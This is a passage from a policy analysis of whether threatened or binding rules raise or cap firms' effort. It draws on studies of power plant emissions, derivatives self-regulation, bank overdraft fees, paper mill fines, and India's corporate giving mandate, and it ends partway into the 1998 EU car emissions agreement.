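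Keohane, Mansur and Voynov (2007), in *Averting Regulatory Enforcement*, tested whether plants at much greater risk of being sued cut their emissions more once the threat became known. They estimated each plant's probability of being sued using data on 249 plants from before the EPA changed its stance, so owners could no longer change that probability. Older plants were at greater risk, as were those that had increased their emissions, invested heavily or belonged to a large utility. Keohane and colleagues then followed monthly sulphur dioxide emissions from 1996 to 2000 at about 100 of the oldest and dirtiest plants.

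From October 1998 until the lawsuits, a plant that was almost certain to be sued cut its emissions by about 33%. A plant one standard deviation (0.28) more likely to be sued than another cut its emissions by about 10% more. The median probability of being sued was 0.07, so the typical cut was only a few per cent. Plants burned coal with less sulphur and probably generated less electricity. Keohane and colleagues found no effect when they repeated the analysis as if the threat had come in 1997, which makes it less likely that the riskier plants were already on a different trend.

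It is less clear whether the threat of lawsuits reduced emissions more than the lawsuits themselves. Plants that the government sued emitted about 18% less afterwards than before October 1998. Keohane and colleagues contrast this with the larger response to the threat and suggest that firms had already adjusted. But their estimates also imply an 18% reduction at a plant that had an even chance of being sued and had not yet been. The comparison therefore depends on how likely lawsuits against the sued plants had seemed beforehand.

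Keohane and colleagues also found that last-minute cuts lowered a plant's chance of being sued, so the owners' response made sense. This evidence is weaker. Plants at high risk of a lawsuit were more likely both to cut emissions and to be sued, which hides any benefit from cutting. The researchers therefore looked only at changes in emissions that followed from changes in a state's electricity demand, which owners do not choose, but demand explained rather little of the change in emissions.

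The 10% and 33% figures probably overstate the benefit to the public. The plants belonged to a national market in sulphur dioxide allowances, in which a plant that emits less can sell its unused allowances or save them for later. Some of the pollution may therefore have moved rather than disappeared, which could still help if it ended up farther from people. A plant that switches coal can also easily switch back. The data end in 2000, and by the time Keohane and colleagues wrote, the Bush administration had brought only one such case.

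### Threats that increase pollution or delay investment

New Source Review also gave owners a reason not to replace old plants. Congress had expected utilities to replace them as they wore out, but old plants were exempt from the strict limits on new ones unless they were modified. Utilities therefore kept generating units from the 1940s running years past their planned retirement. An owner who wanted to make an old plant more efficient had to consider whether the improvement would count as a modification and subject the plant to those limits.

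Bushnell and Wolfram (2006), in *The Economic Effects of Vintage Differentiated Regulations*, tested whether stepped-up enforcement of New Source Review further discouraged plants from upgrading. According to Keohane and colleagues, they found some evidence of an effect on investment, but none on operating and maintenance spending or fuel efficiency. List, Millimet and McHone (2004), in *The Unintended Disincentive in the Clean Air Act*, found that New Source Review led factories outside the power industry to modify their plants less often. So the same threat that led power companies to burn cleaner coal in 1999 may also have discouraged some of them from upgrading.

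Landowners have gone further and destroyed what a rule would have protected. The Endangered Species Act restricts logging near the nests of the red-cockaded woodpecker, which lives in old pine trees. Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, studied more than 1,000 forest plots in North Carolina between 1984 and 1990. The closer a plot was to known woodpeckers, the more likely its owner was to log it, and the younger the trees were when logged. The law was already in force, but it would affect a particular owner only if the birds moved in, so for that owner it was still a threat. The study's main weakness is that plots near woodpeckers may differ in other ways that affect when it pays to log them.

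In these cases, unlike in the 10-unit examples in the previous section, the firm could reduce what the rule would require of it by acting badly first, or by not acting. An anticipated rule is most likely to backfire in this way if it exempts whatever already exists, applies only to firms that make a certain change, or measures cuts from a future baseline. With a future baseline, a firm that expects to have to halve its emissions would rather start from a high figure.

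Regulators can remove the last of these incentives by choosing a baseline in the past. The EPA did this for 33/50, which measured cuts from 1988, and for the metal finishers' 1997 scheme, which measured them from 1992. However, firms can then claim credit for cuts they had already made. This seems to have been less of a problem in 33/50 than critics feared, at least as far as which firms joined. Innes and Sam found that participants had cut their releases by 18.5% between 1988 and 1990, while firms that stayed out had cut theirs by 35.5%.

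Chang and colleagues' finding on investment under proposed rules suggests that firms may delay even when no loophole is involved. A pending rule can therefore increase effort that is cheap to start and stop, such as buying cleaner coal, while discouraging effort that requires a large, irreversible commitment.

### Joining, reporting and polluting less

These studies broadly fit the view in Segerson's 2018 review that voluntary approaches work best under a strong threat. Programmes without one have done poorly. Brouhle and colleagues cite evidence that electricity companies in Climate Challenge, a voluntary scheme to cut greenhouse gases, did no better than those outside it and may have done worse. Members of another scheme, Climate Wise, used less fuel for the first few years, but the difference then disappeared. The most convincing cuts came from the power plants, which faced the most specific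 and expensive threat, but that threat was the enforcement of a statute. For threats of new rules, the evidence on emissions consists of a correlation with Sierra Club membership and a metal-finishing study with a flawed measure. This is enough to believe that pending rules sometimes reduce pollution, but not to estimate by how much.

Threats probably affect whether firms join voluntary schemes more than how much they emit. Sierra Club membership was more firmly linked to joining 33/50 than to lower releases. Among metal finishers, members of the main trade association were 38 percentage points more likely to join the voluntary scheme, yet they seem to have reduced emissions by less than non-members. An association that wants to prevent a rule benefits from having many firms in the scheme, and its members can join at little expense.

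Disclosure raises the same difficulty. *Voluntary climate action and credible regulatory threat* (Hsueh, 2020) examines companies' reporting to the Carbon Disclosure Project, a non-profit that collects emissions data for investors, as the Clean Power Plan approached. The plan, a federal rule on carbon from power plants, never took effect. A company can report its carbon fully and emit as much as before, so a rise in reporting under a threat is evidence about openness, which has its own value, but only indirect evidence about pollution. Results measured in participants or reports should not be combined with results measured in tonnes of emissions.

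In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) examined when companies' commitments to regulate themselves led to better compliance. They studied US industrial sites that were subject to the federal Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Under an EPA policy, a company that looked for its own violations, reported them and promised to prevent more could receive lower penalties. Taking up the offer amounted to a public commitment to self-regulate.

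Sites were more likely to follow through on their commitments when regulators kept them and their competitors under heavy surveillance, and when they had made the commitments without an explicit threat of sanctions. Sites with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through.

Surveillance helped and explicit threats did not, though both are forms of pressure. Short and Toffel's explanation is that some companies regulate themselves partly because they think they should, and that the way officials enforce the law can support or undermine this motive. A simpler explanation may be that a company told to sign up or face penalties can avoid the penalties by signing, and then has little reason to do more, whereas an inspector comes back the following year and looks at what the company has done. On this reading, pressure works when it is aimed at conduct and continues after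 the company signs up.

The main weakness of the study is that companies were not assigned to these conditions at random. A company that volunteers without being threatened probably has better managers than one that waits to be pushed. Officials also tend to threaten sites they suspect, and although Short and Toffel examined past compliance, officials may know things that a site's record does not show. Some of the difference in follow-through may therefore reflect which companies were threatened rather than the effect of the threats. The finding on surveillance is harder to attribute to this kind of selection, because regulators tend to inspect troublesome sites more often, which should make heavily inspected sites look worse.

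Short and Toffel studied sanctions for breaking existing law, so applying their result to a firm that makes promises while a bill is pending is an extrapolation. Such a firm is in some ways in a worse position to follow through, because it made its commitment under pressure and, if the bill dies, no inspector has authority to check whether the firm has kept it. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can draw on companies' own sense of obligation but cannot replace enforcement.

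## Threats and rules in banking and derivatives

In 1995 six Wall Street firms made promises of this kind, and the bills they feared did not pass. The firms dealt in derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or a share price. Bank regulators supervised banks that sold derivatives privately rather than on an exchange, but securities firms sold them through affiliates that no federal agency supervised. *Financial Derivatives* (1994), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, recommended that Congress close this gap. Members introduced six bills on derivatives in 1994 and four more by the middle of 1996.

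### Promises in place of a law

In April 1994, before the auditors reported, Seltzer (1994), writing for the leading securities dealers, offered the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) a voluntary form of supervision. Their trade association then told the chairman of the relevant House committee that the rush of proposals was ill-conceived, according to American Banker's *Trade group favors voluntary oversight*.

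In March 1995 Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Merrill Lynch, Salomon Brothers, Lehman Brothers and CS First Boston announced an agreement. They were "hoping to head off a congressional crackdown", as the Los Angeles Times' *Derivatives Sellers Agree to Police Themselves* (1995) put it. The firms undertook to:

- follow guidance on internal controls, with outside auditors checking that they did;
- send quarterly reports to the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), covering, among other things, their 20 largest exposures to trading partners;
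- use their own models to estimate the loss that they would expect to exceed in only one week out of 100;
- follow guidelines on dealing with less expert customers.

The firms largely did what they had promised. GAO's follow-up, *Financial Derivatives* (1996), records that the two agencies had received every agreed report through August 1996. Five of the six firms reported, and the sixth, CS First Boston, did not because British regulators already supervised its derivatives affiliate. The five reporting firms held over 90% of the derivatives business of American securities firms.

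But the securities firms avoided the most expensive commitment, which was to hold capital against their possible losses. They agreed to report estimates of those losses but refused to tie them to any amount of capital, whereas rules that bank regulators completed in 1996 required banks to hold capital in proportion to similar estimates. The guidelines on customers were also weak. In a letter on House Committee on Commerce letterhead (1995), Representatives John Dingell and Edward Markey pointed out that the firms had claimed to be adopting the practice of giving new customers a written statement of the risks, while under the guidelines a firm only "should consider providing" one. They also asked what would happen if a firm didn't comply, and GAO found that the agreement made no provision for this.

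The agreement helped stop legislation. GAO later closed its recommendation to regulate the dealers, noting that the voluntary group had "replaced the urgency for congressional action" in the absence of a market catastrophe. The sponsor of one of the bills told the House that industry and regulators had carried out its main provisions on their own. This is unusually direct evidence of forestalling because it comes from people who had wanted a law. Lyon and Maxwell use the case as an example. But the bills might have died without the agreement. The SEC's chairman, Arthur Levitt, had resisted legislation because he did not know what to ask for, and Dingell had lost his committee chairmanship to the new Republican majority by the time the firms announced their agreement.

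### From voluntary controls to the 2010 law

A test of the controls came in 1998, when Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund, lost almost 90% of its capital in under nine months. The Federal Reserve arranged a rescue by 14 financial firms, including all six that had signed the 1995 agreement or their successors. In *Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), GAO blamed the fund's creditors and trading partners for failing to enforce their own risk management standards, which the securities firms had volunteered to improve in 1995. However, the banks that lent to the fund had made the same mistakes under binding supervision, so the episode does not show that a law would have worked better than the promises.

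GAO suggested that Congress consider giving the SEC and CFTC authority over the affiliates. But in November 1999 regulators advised Congress against regulating derivatives, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Urges Against Derivatives Regulation*, and the Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000 excluded many privately traded contracts from CFTC oversight. Brooksley Born, who had argued for tighter regulation as head of the CFTC, left in 1999. According to a press account that IATP reposted, nobody wanted to repeat her attempt, and voluntary oversight became the favoured approach.

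The 2000 law removed most of the threat that had produced the 1995 promises. The six firms' reports to the agencies were confidential, so it is hard to tell whether the firms then did less. The agreement did not cover insurance companies' derivatives affiliates. GAO found that these affiliates' business had grown faster than that of banks or securities firms in four of the five years it examined.

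In 2008 taxpayers had to rescue American International Group (AIG), an insurance company that had sold credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults, without being able to cover its losses. Insurance Journal (2011) reported that the government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission attributed the bailout to AIG's poor risk management and to the deregulation of derivatives, which had barred state insurance regulators from supervising the swaps. But AIG also had a federal regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision, which it had effectively chosen and which the Commission considered weak. A statute may constrain a firm little more than a promise would if it lets the firm pick a lenient supervisor.

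Binding rules on derivatives would not have prevented the whole crisis. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission traced the crisis to risky mortgages and concluded that derivatives magnified the losses. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that derivatives played only a minor role except at AIG. Both accept that derivatives mattered at AIG. The damage that firm caused is the strongest evidence against relying on the 1995 agreement, because AIG was not part of it.

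Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010, 15 years after the six firms made their promises. The act imposed capital and margin requirements on dealers (margin is money each side sets aside against losses) and required many trades to go through clearing houses, which stand between buyer and seller. Dealers must report all trades, not just their 20 largest exposures, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Dodd-Frank Wall Street Reform and Consumer Protection Act*. The threat of a law had quickly led the firms to do some reporting, but the capital requirements they had declined to volunteer came only after a disaster.

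### The backlog of unconfirmed trades

Regulators had more success with informal pressure when they asked for something narrower. In 2005 thousands of credit derivatives trades had not been confirmed in writing, which raised the risk of losses if the two sides later disagreed about the terms. The market had grown by 128% in a year, to $12.4 trillion, and back offices could not keep up. On September 15 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York called in 14 large dealers. They committed to cut their outstanding confirmations by 70% by June 2006 and exceeded that target with an average cut of more than 80%, according to Finextra's *Credit derivatives dealers cut backlogs by 80%*. In GlobalCapital's *Novation Protocol Results*, a senior dealer said the time needed to confirm a trade had fallen from weeks to one day.

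These figures come largely from the industry, but GAO's *Credit Derivatives* (2007) also credits the regulators' joint action with clearing the backlogs. The main rival explanation is that dealers were already fixing the problem. IFR's *Derivatives 2005* cites a trade association survey in which the average backlog fell by about a third, from 17.8 business days in 2004 to 11.6 in 2005, as more firms generated confirmations automatically. This was before the dealers had agreed any targets. However, if the survey measured backlogs in days' worth of trading, the number of unconfirmed trades may still have been rising, because the market had more than doubled. In that case, the regulators' pressure reversed the growth of the backlog rather than speeding up a decline that had already begun.

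Several features of the case made success likely:

- The regulators set a number and a date, and they held further meetings to check progress.
- They dealt with 14 firms at once, so no dealer had to pay for improvements while its competitors waited. A dealer cannot confirm a trade alone, so each gained from the others' efforts.
- They already had power over many of the dealers through ordinary supervision. GAO noted in 2009 that although no regulator had authority over the whole market, bank regulators oversaw the banks that acted as dealers.
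- Clearing the backlog cost little compared with the profits of a booming market, and it protected the dealers themselves.

The pressure improved the paperwork, which the targets measured. It did not limit how many swaps a firm could sell or require it to set aside money for losses, and those were the problems at AIG.

Regulators kept extracting commitments from the dealers until 2010, when the Dodd-Frank Act changed the firms' incentives. GlobalCapital's *Dodd-Frank Dampens Dealers' Desire For OTC Changes* describes a letter from the group of supervisors suggesting that the law had made the 14 largest dealers less willing to volunteer further standardisation. Madigan, in *Voluntary commitments take back seat to Dodd-Frank*, reported that people in the market wondered whether the commitment letters had a future. Although the statute appears to have displaced voluntary effort, the dealers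 may have been waiting for the new minimum rules rather than planning to do only what those rules required. In 2010 regulators had not yet written most of the detailed rules, and a dealer that built new systems early risked having to rebuild them.

### Supervision that banks could leave

In 2004 the SEC adopted a voluntary programme to supervise the largest investment banks as whole groups. No law required such supervision, and the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 had allowed it only if a bank asked for it. As an incentive to join, the SEC let a bank's brokerage arm use mathematical models to calculate how much capital it needed, provided that the parent company and affiliates agreed to supervision.

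European law also gave the banks a reason to join. *SEC approves capital rules*, a trade press article, explains that a European directive would have forced American investment banks to ring-fence their European operations if no authority supervised the whole group. An SEC official told the same publication that the rules were made for the US rather than for Europe. If the banks joined because of the directive, then the voluntary programme resulted from a binding law.

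Bear Stearns, a participant in the SEC's voluntary supervision programme, collapsed in March 2008. In September Christopher Cox, the SEC's chairman, ended the programme and said that "voluntary regulation does not work". In a statement that the SEC published, he argued that the programme was flawed from the start because banks could opt in or out, which weakened its authority. According to SEC Actions' *The Collapse of Bear Stearns And The SEC's Requests For Additional Authority*, no American investment bank holding companies were left to supervise by then.

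Cox's verdict is often the one people remember, but he had reasons to favour it. He had been asking Congress for more authority, and blaming the programme's design drew attention away from how his agency had run it. The SEC's inspector general reported on the same events that week in *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008). Scholl wrote in *SEC Dropped The Ball* that the auditors found "serious deficiencies" in the SEC's oversight, and that Bear Stearns had not always complied with the spirit of the programme. The European directive also makes the opt-out less convincing as an explanation, because a bank that left would have faced the ring-fencing it had joined the programme to avoid.

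A companion audit examined another SEC programme, which was mandatory. Brokers had to file documents about the risks of their affiliates, but nearly a third of the firms failed to do so, according to the summary on beSpacific, a legal news site. The SEC had not enforced the requirement, so a binding rule also failed at the same agency, at the same time, because no one was checking compliance.

Large investment banks were heavily indebted well before the 2004 programme, which some critics blame for letting them borrow too much. GAO figures published after the hedge fund rescue show that at the end of 1998 Goldman Sachs had $34 of assets for every dollar of capital, Merrill Lynch $30, Lehman Brothers $28 and Morgan Stanley $22. The programme failed to reduce this risk, which is a serious failing in a supervisor, but the figures cast doubt on the claim that it created the risk.

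### Overdraft fees

The Dodd-Frank Act also created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which began pressuring banks over overdraft fees in late 2021. A bank charges an overdraft fee when it covers a payment that exceeds the customer's balance, and a non-sufficient funds (NSF) fee when it refuses the payment. The CFPB's *Overdraft/NSF Revenue in 2023 down more than 50% versus pre-pandemic levels* reports that banks' combined revenue from the two fees was $11 billion to $12 billion a year from 2015 to 2019, $7.7 billion in 2022, and $5.8 billion in 2023.

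The CFPB published reports comparing banks' fees, and in 2022 it stepped up its supervision. By April 2024 financial institutions had agreed to refund more than $240 million, most of it for overdraft fees that the CFPB (2024) considered unfair because customers could not have anticipated them. Quarterly overdraft revenue fell from $2.2 billion at the start of 2022 to $1.6 billion at the end, then stayed flat throughout 2023, before the agency proposed its overdraft rule for the largest institutions in January 2024. Banks made the cuts while they faced publicity, inspections and the possibility of a rule.

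Other causes probably contributed. Relief payments during the pandemic left many customers with more in their accounts, so fewer overdrew. But customers were spending down that money in 2022, while fee revenue was still falling. Reg Report's *Banks saw 4Q 22 revenue from overdraft, NSF fees down* (2023) also cites the CFPB's point that this revenue normally rises in the second half of the year. Competition is harder to rule out, since a bank that drops a fee can advertise this and its rivals may have to follow. Rising interest rates in 2022 also made deposits more valuable to banks, so giving up fees to keep customers cost them less.

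By October 2023, 27 of the 30 banks that had earned most from these fees in 2021 had abolished NSF fees, but 16 of the 20 largest credit unions, which are owned by their members, still charged them, according to Compliance Cohort's *CFPB Says Vast majority of NSF Fees Have Been Eliminated*. Both groups faced much the same prospect of a rule, but the banks at the top of the CFPB's published lists had more bad publicity to avoid.

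The cuts reflected real effort, since banks mostly did not replace the lost revenue with other fees. The eight largest banks lost $3.4 billion in overdraft and NSF revenue in 2022 and gained only $97 million from other fees, according to American Banker's *4Q overdraft revenue fell 50% in three years, CFPB says*. Some substitution did occur at individual banks, with other fees rising by 28% at PNC and 11% at TD Bank.

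The CFPB's final rule, issued in December 2024, would have required banks and credit unions with more than $10 billion in assets to limit overdraft fees to $5 or to their costs, or else treat overdrafts as loans. Congress repealed the rule under the Congressional Review Act in 2025, before it took effect, which left banks free to charge what they had charged in 2019.

The latest report the CFPB lists in its series *Trends in overdraft/non-sufficient fund (NSF) fee revenue and practices* dates from April 2024, so the series cannot show whether banks have reversed the cuts. Banks that publicly abolished NSF fees would find it embarrassing to bring them back. Any reversal is more likely to begin with higher overdraft fees or slower waivers, which would attract less notice. Banks with more than $1 billion in assets have had to report their overdraft and NSF fee revenue since 2015. If that revenue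 stays near $5.8 billion a year now that the rule is gone, competition and habit are probably sustaining the cuts. If it climbs back towards $11 billion, the banks were mostly responding to the threat of the rule.

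## How a legal minimum raises effort, and when it caps it

Once a rule is in force, a firm can weigh the cost of each extra unit of effort against the penalty it avoids. Suppose the firm from the earlier examples, for which x units of abatement cost x squared, now faces a law requiring 10 units. Its expected fine (the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it) is 12 for each missing unit. It will cut 6 units, because the seventh would cost 13 and save only 12. If the expected fine rises to 20 a unit, the firm will cut all 10. If it rises to 40, the firm will still cut 10, because the eleventh unit would cost 21 and avoid no fine.

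The form of the fine also matters. A firm that expects to pay a flat fine of 90 for any shortfall, however small, will make no effort to comply, because full compliance costs 100 and partial compliance would not reduce the fine. If it expects to pay 110, it will comply in full.

In this calculation, a legal minimum does not by itself cap effort. A firm that was cutting 12 units because its customers paid extra for clean products still has those customers after the law passes. It will do less only if the law removes one of its reasons for doing more. The clearest example is a firm that made the extra effort to prevent the law from passing. A law can also reduce the credit a firm gets for its effort, or show the firm that the consequences of doing less are milder than it had feared.

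### Aiming below the limit

The calculation also assumes that a firm controls its results exactly, but a factory's pollution varies with the weather, the raw materials and the state of its equipment. Suppose the limit is 100 units a month and a factory's results vary around its target with a standard deviation of 10, so about two-thirds of months fall within 10 units of the target. If the factory aims at 100, it will break the limit in half of all months. Aiming at 90 reduces that to 16%, and aiming at 80 to about 2%. A factory with a standard deviation of 20 would have to aim at 60 to break the limit in only 2% of months.

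Stricter enforcement can therefore change the behavior of a firm that almost always complies. If each unit of pollution costs 1 to remove, and each violation costs the firm 185 on average, including violations that go unfined, the firm's best target is 80 units of pollution. If the regulator becomes twice as likely to impose a fine, the best target falls to about 77.

### Fines at American paper mills

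Shimshack and Ward (2008), in *Enforcement and Over-Compliance*, looked for this effect at 251 large pulp and paper mills in 28 US states. They used monthly reports from 1990 to 2004, except 1997, on suspended solids and on organic matter, which uses up a river's oxygen as it breaks down. On average, mills discharged 38% of the organic matter and 31% of the solids their permits allowed. In a typical month, about 1% of mills broke a limit. The states imposed only 39 fines for these violations, totaling about $1.3 million.

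In the year after a state fined one mill, the other mills in that state discharged about 6% less organic matter and 8% less solids. Shimshack and Ward attribute this to managers judging how serious a regulator is by what it has recently done to anyone. Most of the reduction came from mills already within the law. Even the mill at the 90th percentile discharged only 75% of its limit for organic matter and 62% for solids, and discharges fell at every level of the distribution they examined.

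Chance seems to be a large part of the reason. About half of the organic matter violations came from mills that normally discharged less than half their limit. Mills with a higher risk of breaking that limit by accident responded more strongly to a fine on a neighbour. The risk of breaking the limit on solids made no clear difference. Solids probably fell because the same treatment removes both pollutants, so mills trying to stay under the organic matter limit removed solids as well.

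A change of administration, or something else in a state, could have caused both the fines and the cuts in discharges. When Shimshack and Ward reassigned the fines in their data to mills at random, they found almost no effect. This makes a nationwide cause unlikely but does not rule out a local one. The mills reported their own discharges, although managers who lied risked prison.

Shimshack and Ward do not try to explain why mills stayed so far below their limits in ordinary years, though they mention customers, neighbours, and equipment bought in case the limits tightened as possible reasons. Their study therefore supports the claim that enforcement adds to overcompliance, by 6% to 8% in this case, but not that enforcement accounts for most of it.

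### Products that cluster at a threshold

A carmaker can control a car's weight far more closely than a mill can control its wastewater, so it needs almost no margin. Ito and Sallee (2018), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, studied Japanese fuel-economy rules, which lower the target in steps as a car's weight rises. Suppose, for illustration, that cars up to 1,500 kg must travel 14 km per litre and heavier cars 12 km. A 1,490 kg car that gets 13 km per litre fails, but it passes if the maker adds 11 kg.

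Japanese carmakers responded in this way. In an early draft, Ito and Sallee estimated that 10% of vehicles clustered at the weight steps, and that the added weight caused $1,500 of harm to others per affected car, or $700 million a year across the Japanese market. This is evidence that firms exploit a threshold when they can, but not that efficient cars became less efficient, because the cars clustered by weight rather than fuel economy.

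Energy labels come closer to being a ceiling. ENERGY STAR is a voluntary American label for efficient appliances. A refrigerator that far exceeds the requirement gets the same label as one that just meets it, so the label gives manufacturers no reason to go further. In *Bunching with the Stars*, Houde (2018) found that manufacturers offer products that bunch at the requirement. For refrigerators, they charge a premium that matches what the average customer will pay for the label. In *The Incidence of Coarse Certification*, Houde warns that this kind of label may crowd out high quality.

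Researchers cannot tell from bunching alone whether a rule has acted as a ceiling. As with the landlords and their smoke alarms, the products at the threshold may be bad ones that improved, good ones that got worse, or both. To tell these apart, researchers need records of the same firms before and after the rule.

### Corporate giving in India

The best records of this kind concern spending on good causes, not safety. India's Companies Act of 2013 requires companies above certain size or profit thresholds to spend at least 2% of their average profits on causes such as education, health and the environment, or explain why they did not. The rule took effect in the financial year ending March 2015.

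Dharmapala and Khanna (2016), in *The Impact of Mandated Corporate Social Responsibility*, compared the 100 largest companies before and after the mandate. Companies that had been spending less than 2% increased their spending, and those that had been spending more reduced it towards 2%. The increases were larger than the cuts, so total spending rose. Dharmapala and Khanna checked whether the companies that cut spending were only returning to normal after an unusually generous year, and this does not seem to explain the cuts.

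Rajgopal and Tantri also found that companies that had voluntarily spent more than 2% cut their spending. *What Happens When CSR Is Mandated?* (2022), Columbia Business School's summary of their research, reports a fall of 33%. The size of the effect is unsettled, since the school had reported a fall of 67% based on an earlier version of the work.

The summary also claims that the law reduced total spending, which contradicts Dharmapala and Khanna. It also contradicts *Regulation-induced CSR* (Chhaochharia, Sen and Xu, 2021), which found that annual spending roughly tripled, rising by about 100 billion rupees ($1.5 billion). Some of that increase may be giving that went unreported before the law, when most companies did not have to disclose it. But the 100 largest companies did have to disclose their spending in the year before the law, and their total rose too. The law more likely raised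 total spending while leading the most generous companies to give less.

The extra money also seems to have helped. Chhaochharia and colleagues estimate that each additional million rupees (about $15,000) spent on education in a district was associated with 49 more pupils and two more teachers. They found that companies' spending bunched around 2% of profits only after the law took effect.

The generous companies probably cut back because giving no longer set them apart. Rajgopal and Tantri (2023), in *Does a Government Mandate Crowd Out Voluntary Corporate Social Responsibility?*, found that these companies spent more on advertising afterwards, apparently to recover the lost publicity. An Indian executive quoted by Columbia Business School recalled that charitable giving had been a big reputation builder and complained that "now it's just about legal compliance".

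### When a fine works like a price

Crowding out happens when a rule or payment weakens the reasons people already had for doing the right thing. The best-known evidence comes from ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, which closed at 4 p.m. Parents often came late, and a teacher had to wait with their children. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) counted late pick-ups for four weeks. Six centres chosen at random then began charging 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for arriving more than 10 minutes late. Twelve weeks later they dropped the fine.

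| Average late pick-ups per centre per week | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | 8 | 10 |
| During the fine (weeks 5–16) | 16 | 9 |
| After the fine (weeks 17–20) | 19 | 8 |

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations and say their data cannot show which is right. Parents may have felt they should not take advantage of a teacher's kindness, then come to see the extra time as a service they could buy. Or, because the contract did not say what would happen to parents who were often late, they may have feared something serious, such as losing their child's place, until the fine gave them reason to believe that nothing worse would happen. The second explanation more easily accounts for the late pick-ups after the centres dropped the fine, because parents still knew that the manager was lenient.

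The result may not apply directly to companies. The fine was small, and Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a large enough one would have reduced lateness. The effect may not be general even among parents, since survey respondents asked to imagine the same situation said a fine would make them more punctual. Indian companies also did not treat the penalty for ignoring the 2% rule as a price. It was 10,000 rupees (about $150) for the first day and 1,000 for each further day, and officials almost never imposed it. Ignoring the rule would have been the cheapest option, yet most companies spent substantial sums.

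The explanation based on information applies better to firms. Like the parents before the fine, a firm facing an open threat doesn't know how bad the consequences of carelessness might be. If legislators then pass a law with small penalties, the firm may conclude that this is the worst they will do. The paper mills drew the opposite lesson from a fine, because it showed that the regulator was willing to act. A new penalty should therefore reduce effort when it is milder than firms had feared and increase it when it is harsher. The parallel with the parents is imperfect, since a firm can usually find out whether legislators are preparing a stricter law.

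### Careful firms and their competitors

Defenders of legal minimums can accept that some careful firms will cut back. They first argue that laggards' increases outweigh those cuts, as the rise in total giving in India suggests. The safety gain is probably larger than the spending figures imply because, as with the smoke alarms, the first precautions usually do the most good.

They also argue that a minimum protects careful firms from competitors who spend less on safety. Suppose that two firms make similar products and customers cannot tell which is safer. One spends 8 per item on safety and the other spends 2, so the careful firm must charge 6 more or earn 6 less. It may not be able to do this for long. If a rule requires measures that cost 6, the other firm must raise its spending to 6, and the gap shrinks to 2. The careful firm might still cut back from 8 to 6. A researcher comparing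 it before and after the rule would conclude that the rule had capped its effort, even though competition might have driven its spending down to 2 without the rule.

This argument applies when customers cannot see what a firm spends on safety, or do not care. When they can see it and reward it, as with corporate giving in India, a minimum reduces what careful firms gain by standing out. The rule must also cover the competitors that matter, which the derivatives dealers' 1995 agreement failed to do. A national law covers foreign competitors only if it applies to what they sell in the country.

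Legislators can also raise a minimum once it exists. By then they have an agency that collects data, and firms that already exceed the minimum may support a higher one to raise their rivals' costs. But a minimum that stays the same for 20 years while technology improves will eventually require less than a careless firm would do anyway.

### What turns a floor into a ceiling

Firms are more likely to exceed a minimum if they expect officials to enforce it, and that expectation needs renewing. Shimshack and Ward's earlier paper, *Enforcement and Environmental Compliance*, found that one fine cut the statewide violation rate by about two-thirds in the following year. Other research they cite suggests that the effect fades quickly after 12 months. India's experience shows that firms may comply with little enforcement when they have to publish what they spend. But publicity mainly brought companies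 up to the 2% minimum, and did not keep the more generous ones above it.

Chance gives firms a reason to exceed a legal minimum only if they could miss it by accident. A company that must spend 2% of its profits can hit that figure almost exactly, and one that must publish a document either does so or doesn't. Much of what California's SB 53 requires of AI developers is similar, so the law is unlikely to produce the margin of safety seen at the paper mills.

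The incentive also weakens when outcomes depend too much on chance. With a limit of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, a factory that lowers its target from 90 to 80 cuts its risk of a violation from 16% to 2%. If the standard deviation were 100, the same change would cut the risk only from 46% to 42%. A rule that punishes firms only after a rare disaster weakens the incentive in this way.

A minimum is also more likely to become a ceiling if firms can improve the measured figure more cheaply than the outcome it represents. Japanese carmakers could qualify for an easier target by adding a few kilograms to a car, and European carmakers tuned cars to do well in laboratory tests. Raising the minimum then leads to more gaming and perhaps little real improvement. Inspectors can reduce gaming by choosing a measure that is hard to manipulate or checking results in conditions the firm does not control.

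Finally, firms that expect a stricter minimum may prepare for it early. Suppose a filter that meets the current limit costs 10 and one that also meets a tighter limit costs 14. A factory that buys the cheaper filter must spend another 14 if the limit tightens. Ignoring interest, the better filter is worth buying if the chance of a tighter limit exceeds about 29%. If nobody expects the limit to change, the factory will buy the cheaper one and keep it until it wears out. A regulator can encourage the better purchase by announcing the next limit and its date. Setting the limit at whatever the cleanest factory achieves would discourage that purchase, because of the ratchet effect.

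## European cars and British soft drinks: voluntary targets, then law

European carmakers promised in 1998 to cut their cars' carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions, and in 2009 the European Union passed a law regulating those emissions. In 2016 the British government set food companies a voluntary target for sugar and announced a levy on sugary soft drinks. In both cases, firms learned of the binding measure years before they had to pay anything under it.

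### The 1998 car agreement

In 1995 the average new car sold in the EU emitted 186 grams of CO2 per kilometre. EU governments wanted this down to 120 grams by 2010. The European Parliament called for legal limits, but the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, preferred a deal with the manufacturers. In June 1998 it promised Parliament that it would consider binding legislation if the talks failed. A month later the European manufacturers' association pledged to reach an average of 140 grams by 2008. Japanese and Korean manufacturers then made the same pledge for 2009.

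The European manufacturers wrote their aim of preventing a law into their commitment, which is annexed to the European Commission's *Implementing the EC strategy to reduce CO2 emissions from cars* (1998). In it, they assume that the commitment is a "complete and sufficient substitute" for new rules on fuel consumption or CO2 as long as they keep their word. The Commission kept its right to propose a law, but the agreement had two weaknesses.

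First, the target applied to the average of all the members' sales, and official reports would not include individual companies' results, which encouraged free-riding.

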